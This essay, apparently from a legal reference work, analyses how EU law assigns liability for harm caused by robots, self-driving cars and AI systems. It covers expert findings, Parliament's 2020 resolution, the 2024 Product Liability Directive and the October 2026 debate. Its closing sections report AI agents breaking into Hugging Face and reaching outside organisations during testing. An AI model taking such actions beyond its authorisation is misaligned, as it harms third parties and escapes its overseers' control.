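Finding 9 recommends strict liability for technology that operates outside private environments and "may typically cause significant harm". The experts argued that people who face similar dangers should get similar protection, so if a pedestrian does not have to prove fault when a car hits her, she should not have to when an equally dangerous robot does. They did not think that novelty alone justified strict liability. For the time being, they mainly had in mind vehicles, drones, and robots above a certain weight and speed, such as delivery and cleaning robots. Smart home appliances would typically not qualify.

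In Illustration 6, a robot carrying heavy parts leaves a factory because its sensors are faulty and hits a passer-by on the street. The rules for motor vehicles may not apply, but the experts think the passer-by should be able to claim compensation from the factory without proving fault. If the same robot hit a worker inside the factory, a workers' compensation scheme would pay.

The experts say strict liability "may not be appropriate" for surgical robots, for similar reasons. These robots stay in a confined environment where they can injure only a few people, and those people have other protection, usually a contract with the hospital. If strict liability does not apply, a patient who has no claim in contract, and whose hospital took proper care, would have to rely on finding 18 for compensation.

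### Who pays when a self-driving car has two operators

Strict liability would fall on the operator, the person who controls the risk of running the technology and benefits from running it. The experts preferred "operator" to "owner", "user" or "keeper" because the owner of an autonomous machine may control very little of what it does.

In Illustration 7, the owner of a privately owned self-driving car is the frontend operator, because the owner decides whether to take it shopping or on a business trip, and how often, when and where. The backend operator is the manufacturer or another company that runs the cloud navigation, updates the maps and driving software using data from the whole fleet, and decides when the car needs maintenance. In a robotaxi service, one company may be both.

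Under finding 11, whichever operator has more control over the risks is strictly liable. The experts did not use benefit to choose between them because it is often very difficult to quantify. They do not say which operator is liable in their illustration. In an invented accident with the same car, the owner sends it to the supermarket and, after a faulty overnight update, it fails to brake for a cyclist. The owner put the cyclist at risk by starting the trip, but the backend operator determined how the car drove, so the backend operator would probably be liable. With simpler machines, it could easily be the owner. In Illustration 9, a retailer keeps delivering by drone in a storm that anyone could have foreseen, and a drone falls on a passer-by. The retailer decided when to fly, and the experts think it may be liable for fault as well as strictly.

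The experts discussed at length whether the owner or the producer of a self-driving car should be strictly liable. They pointed out that if producers were liable, owners would still pay for the insurance through the price of the car. The choice therefore mostly affects who has a reason to make the car safer and whom the victim has to identify to claim compensation.

The experts recognised that an injured cyclist is in no position to compare two operators' control over a software system, so they would ideally have lawmakers decide in advance which operator is liable. For cars that need no human ready to take over (levels 4 and 5 on the usual scale), the law could hold liable the provider that runs the system and enters the car in the national register. That provider would take out the insurance and recover the premiums through its fees. If several companies run the backend, one of them would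 have to be the responsible operator for each car. Lawmakers may also have to reconsider old defences, such as one for unavoidable events, because these assume a human driver.

### The case for one liable party per technology

Bertolini and Episcopo, who criticized finding 8, also objected to this scheme in 2021. Finding 9 sets no threshold for "significant harm", so operators could not be sure beforehand which kind of liability applied to them. A doctor who relied on diagnostic software might find out only in court, after a patient was harmed. Bertolini and Episcopo also doubt that anyone has enough safety data to rank new technologies by risk, especially when updates keep changing them. They see no reason to limit strict liability to severe harm, since people with small claims may not think it worth suing if they must prove fault.

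They are just as critical of the emphasis on movement and public spaces. A smart home device can burn down a house and kill the guests. Trading or diagnostic software can do severe harm without moving. If mobile factory robots counted as high-risk and fixed ones did not, factories might choose fixed robots to avoid the liability.

The house fire is a good counterexample. A guest, like the passer-by in Illustration 6, has no contract with the device's operator and never agreed to the risk. It is hard to see why only the passer-by should be able to claim without proving fault.

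Bertolini and Episcopo also object that the scheme gives victims too many possible defendants. The cyclist might have a claim against the owner for fault, the backend operator under strict liability, and the manufacturer for a defect, because the experts wanted all these kinds of liability to coexist. Bertolini and Episcopo want lawmakers to choose, for each class of technology, one party for victims to claim from first, whether or not that party was at fault.

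The experts have a partial answer to this. The registered provider of a self-driving car would be such a party, and the cyclist could claim from the provider alone. Finding 29 helps in some other cases. Suppose three companies jointly market a sensor, an app and a cloud service as one home alarm system. The victim can claim the full amount from any of the three if she proves that at least one element caused the damage in a way that triggers liability, even if she can't prove which one. Courts would look at how far the companies market the elements together, how much the elements depend on each other technically, and how specific the combination is. The rule does not cover unrelated companies whose products happen to interact.

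Bertolini and Episcopo have the better argument on vagueness. A statute that only copied finding 9 would leave many operators unsure whether it covered them. The legislature could largely meet this objection by listing the machines it means, roughly as the experts suggested for self-driving cars and as Parliament later proposed for AI in general.

### Producers, software and updates

Findings 13 to 15 would make producers liable for defects in software as well as in physical goods. The experts again relied on functional equivalence, arguing that digital content now does many of the jobs that physical goods did when the EU wrote its product liability law in 1985.

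Finding 14 extends the producer's liability past the date of sale, for as long as the producer controls the updates. A bad update would count as a defect, and so would a missing safety update that the producer had to provide. Producers would also lose the development risk defence, which protects them if nobody could have discovered the defect at the time. The experts reason that the producer of a system that keeps learning can predict that something unforeseen may happen, even if it can't predict what.

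Under finding 15, the victim would still have to prove that the technology caused her harm. The producer would then have to disprove a defect if it would be disproportionately difficult or expensive for the victim to prove how safe the product should have been, or that it fell short of that standard.

These findings weaken the surgical robot as an example for finding 18. The patient has no product liability claim under the 1985 law, but under finding 14 she could claim from the producer if a remote update caused the malfunction. The hospital's liability would then matter mainly when there was no defect or she could not prove one.

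### The Commission and Parliament in 2020

The European Commission responded to the experts in a February 2020 report on the safety and liability implications of AI, the Internet of Things and robotics. It asked for views on strict liability, possibly with compulsory insurance, for AI with a "specific risk profile". Its examples included vehicles, drones and delivery robots, which the experts had also named, and services such as traffic management. For all other AI, which it expected to be the large majority, the Commission was considering whether to change the burden of proving fault and causation. It also mentioned the experts' concern about defendants who fail to log data or refuse to share it. Separately, it considered revisiting the 1985 product liability law to clarify how it applied to software and to products that change after sale.

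The surgical robot would belong to this large majority, and making fault easier to prove does not help a patient if the hospital was not at fault. The Commission did write that victims of AI should not have less protection than victims of similar products and services. This resembles functional equivalence, but it compares technologies with each other, while the experts also compared machines with people. In discussing autonomy, the Commission asked how anyone could show that an AI system was at fault, but it did not address the experts' answer in findings 18 and 19.

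The European Parliament wanted to go further. In *Civil liability regime for artificial intelligence* (2020), a resolution of 20 October, it asked the Commission for a regulation on operators' liability, which would apply directly in every member state. The resolution passed by 626 votes to 25, with 40 abstentions, according to Parliament's summary. Parliament agreed with finding 8 that AI systems do not need legal personality, and asked for product liability to be revised along the lines of findings 13 to 15.

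They also took over strict liability and the two kinds of operator, but changed both. An annex would list every high-risk system, and the Commission would review the list at least every six months. This largely answers the objection about vagueness. High risk meant a significant potential to harm one or more people in a way that is random and goes beyond what one can reasonably expect. The system did not have to move about in public. A surgical robot that malfunctions unforeseeably seems to fit this definition well. If the list had included such robots, the German patient could have claimed from the hospital, even though it had been careful, without relying on finding 18.

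If there were several operators, each would be liable to the victim for the full amount, and they would then divide the cost according to their control over the risk. The cyclist could claim from the car's owner or from the backend operator, while the experts would make only one of them strictly liable. But the European Parliament excluded backend operators covered by product liability law, and in the same resolution wanted that law to cover backend operators. For the car in Illustration 7, this could leave the owner as the only strictly liable operator, nearly the opposite of what the experts had in mind, and the cyclist would have to prove a defect to claim from the company that controls the driving.

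The resolution's preamble comes close to finding 18 by stating that people harmed by AI should have the same level of protection as in cases without AI. But members justified the operator's liability by comparing the operator to a car owner, not an employer, and their paragraphs on operators contain no rule for machines that do an employee's work.

### The 2024 Product Liability Directive

In 2022 the Commission proposed two directives instead of the regulation that Parliament wanted. One covered product liability and the other covered fault-based claims over AI. Only the product liability directive became law, as the European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products and repealing Council Directive 85/374/EEC* (2024).

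The new Product Liability Directive follows findings 13 to 15 closely in most respects. Software now counts as a product, and DataGuidance's *EU* (2024) cites a recital that treats the developer of an AI system as a manufacturer. Alex Januschewsky, an Austrian business owner, explains in *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026) that manufacturers can be liable for a faulty update or a missing security update for as long as they control the software. Free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a business is exempt. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, courts can presume that a product was defective or that the defect caused the damage. They can also order a company to present its evidence in an understandable form, which Reed Smith's law firm alert *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) calls a significant change for countries with limited disclosure.

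The directive departs from the experts mainly by keeping the development risk defence, though member states can opt out. According to Reed Smith, Finland will continue to exclude the defence and Germany will keep it, with its existing exception for genetic engineering. In the German patient's case, the manufacturer may therefore have a defence under the new law if nobody could have discovered the defect behind the robot's malfunction, as the hospital already does under § 831.

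The directive has no equivalent of finding 18. It covers liability for defects, and a hospital that merely uses a robot is not the robot's manufacturer. In Januschewsky's assessment, a tax adviser who drafts letters to clients with ChatGPT likewise does not become a manufacturer, and the existing rules govern her liability for mistakes in the letters. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) explains that a company that sells an AI agent under its own brand, by contrast, is liable without fault for harm to people, but not for money that the agent loses. It gives JPMorgan as an example of a firm that leaves such losses with the customer.

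Article 2(4)(b) preserves national tort rules that make someone liable on grounds other than a defect. Denmark is relying on it to keep its own fault-based rules for distributors. Vicarious liability also rests on grounds other than a defect, so whether a hospital is liable for its robot still depends on national law, and the German, Austrian and Polish provisions work as they did in 2019. Any of these countries could adopt finding 18 on its own.

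The new rules apply to products that go on the market or into service after 8 December 2026, a date that the EU corrected because the original text was a day out. A robot that a hospital starts using in November 2026 therefore stays under the old law. Member states have until 9 December to change their national laws, and many have been slow. In late summer, Reed Smith counted three countries that had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania), twelve with draft laws, including Germany and Poland, and seven that had only taken first steps. It knew of no public progress in the other five, which included Spain and Greece.

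Germany has since completed its law, which the Bundestag passed on 8 October and the official gazette published on 27 October. Austria's justice ministry sent a draft to parliament on 23 October and took comments until 12 November, but Januschewsky found no government bill in parliament on 4 December, five days before the deadline.

### The withdrawal of the AI Liability Directive

The second proposal of 2022, the AI Liability Directive, would have made it easier for people harmed by AI systems to prove fault and causation. The Commission had considered this approach for most AI in 2020, and it matches the experts' findings on proof rather than finding 18. The directive would still have required someone to be at fault, so it would not have helped the patient of the careful hospital.

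The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the withdrawal as part of a drive to simplify EU law and make the EU more competitive. *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad* (Soares, 2026), however, reports that Commissioner Jozef Síkela, speaking for the Commission in a parliamentary debate on 22 October 2026, said it had supported the directive, but that national governments were very reluctant and no agreement was likely soon. He added that the revised product liability law and the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI safety, already cover certain aspects of liability.

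### The dispute of October 2026

The debate followed several incidents with AI agents. In the summer, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. According to *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), the Commission was looking into reports that OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents had reached outside organisations during testing. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) notes that the Commission was still questioning both companies in late November.

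Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese Socialist member of the European Parliament, called the directive's withdrawal a big mistake and urged the Commission to propose it again. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green member, wants a new liability act that also covers the testing and development of AI. She compared AI companies to the maker of an exploding phone charger, whom nobody would hesitate to hold liable.

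Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member, replied that the AI Act already gives the EU a full rulebook, parts of which are not yet in force. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, had also said repeatedly that month that the Act was enough to deal with the risks of autonomous agents. The centre-right is not entirely united on this, as Axel Voss, a German conservative, proposed international AI inspections with liability requirements.

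The Act does little to ensure that victims are compensated. Soares reports that Brando Benifei, an Italian Socialist who helped negotiate it, told an interviewer that its fines can punish a company without compensating anyone. The new product liability law does compensate victims, but it applies only to products that are on the market or in service, and an agent that a developer is still testing may be neither. Van Sparrentak's demand would cover harm caused by such an agent.

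Most of these demands are about the companies that develop AI, while finding 18 is about whoever uses it in place of a person. Suppose an accounting firm uses an AI agent for bookkeeping, and the agent damages a client's records. A liability act for developers would let the client claim from the company that built the agent. Finding 18 would let the client claim from the accounting firm, on the same terms as if a human bookkeeper had damaged the records. Lawmakers could adopt both, and the client might well prefer to sue the firm, which is closer and easier to identify.

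The two overlap when a developer runs its own agent, as OpenAI did with the agents that broke into Hugging Face. If the agents were doing work that employees would otherwise have done, such as security testing, finding 18 would treat the break-in like one by an employee. Hugging Face would probably have a good claim under a rule like Poland's, but OpenAI might have a defence under a rule like Germany's.
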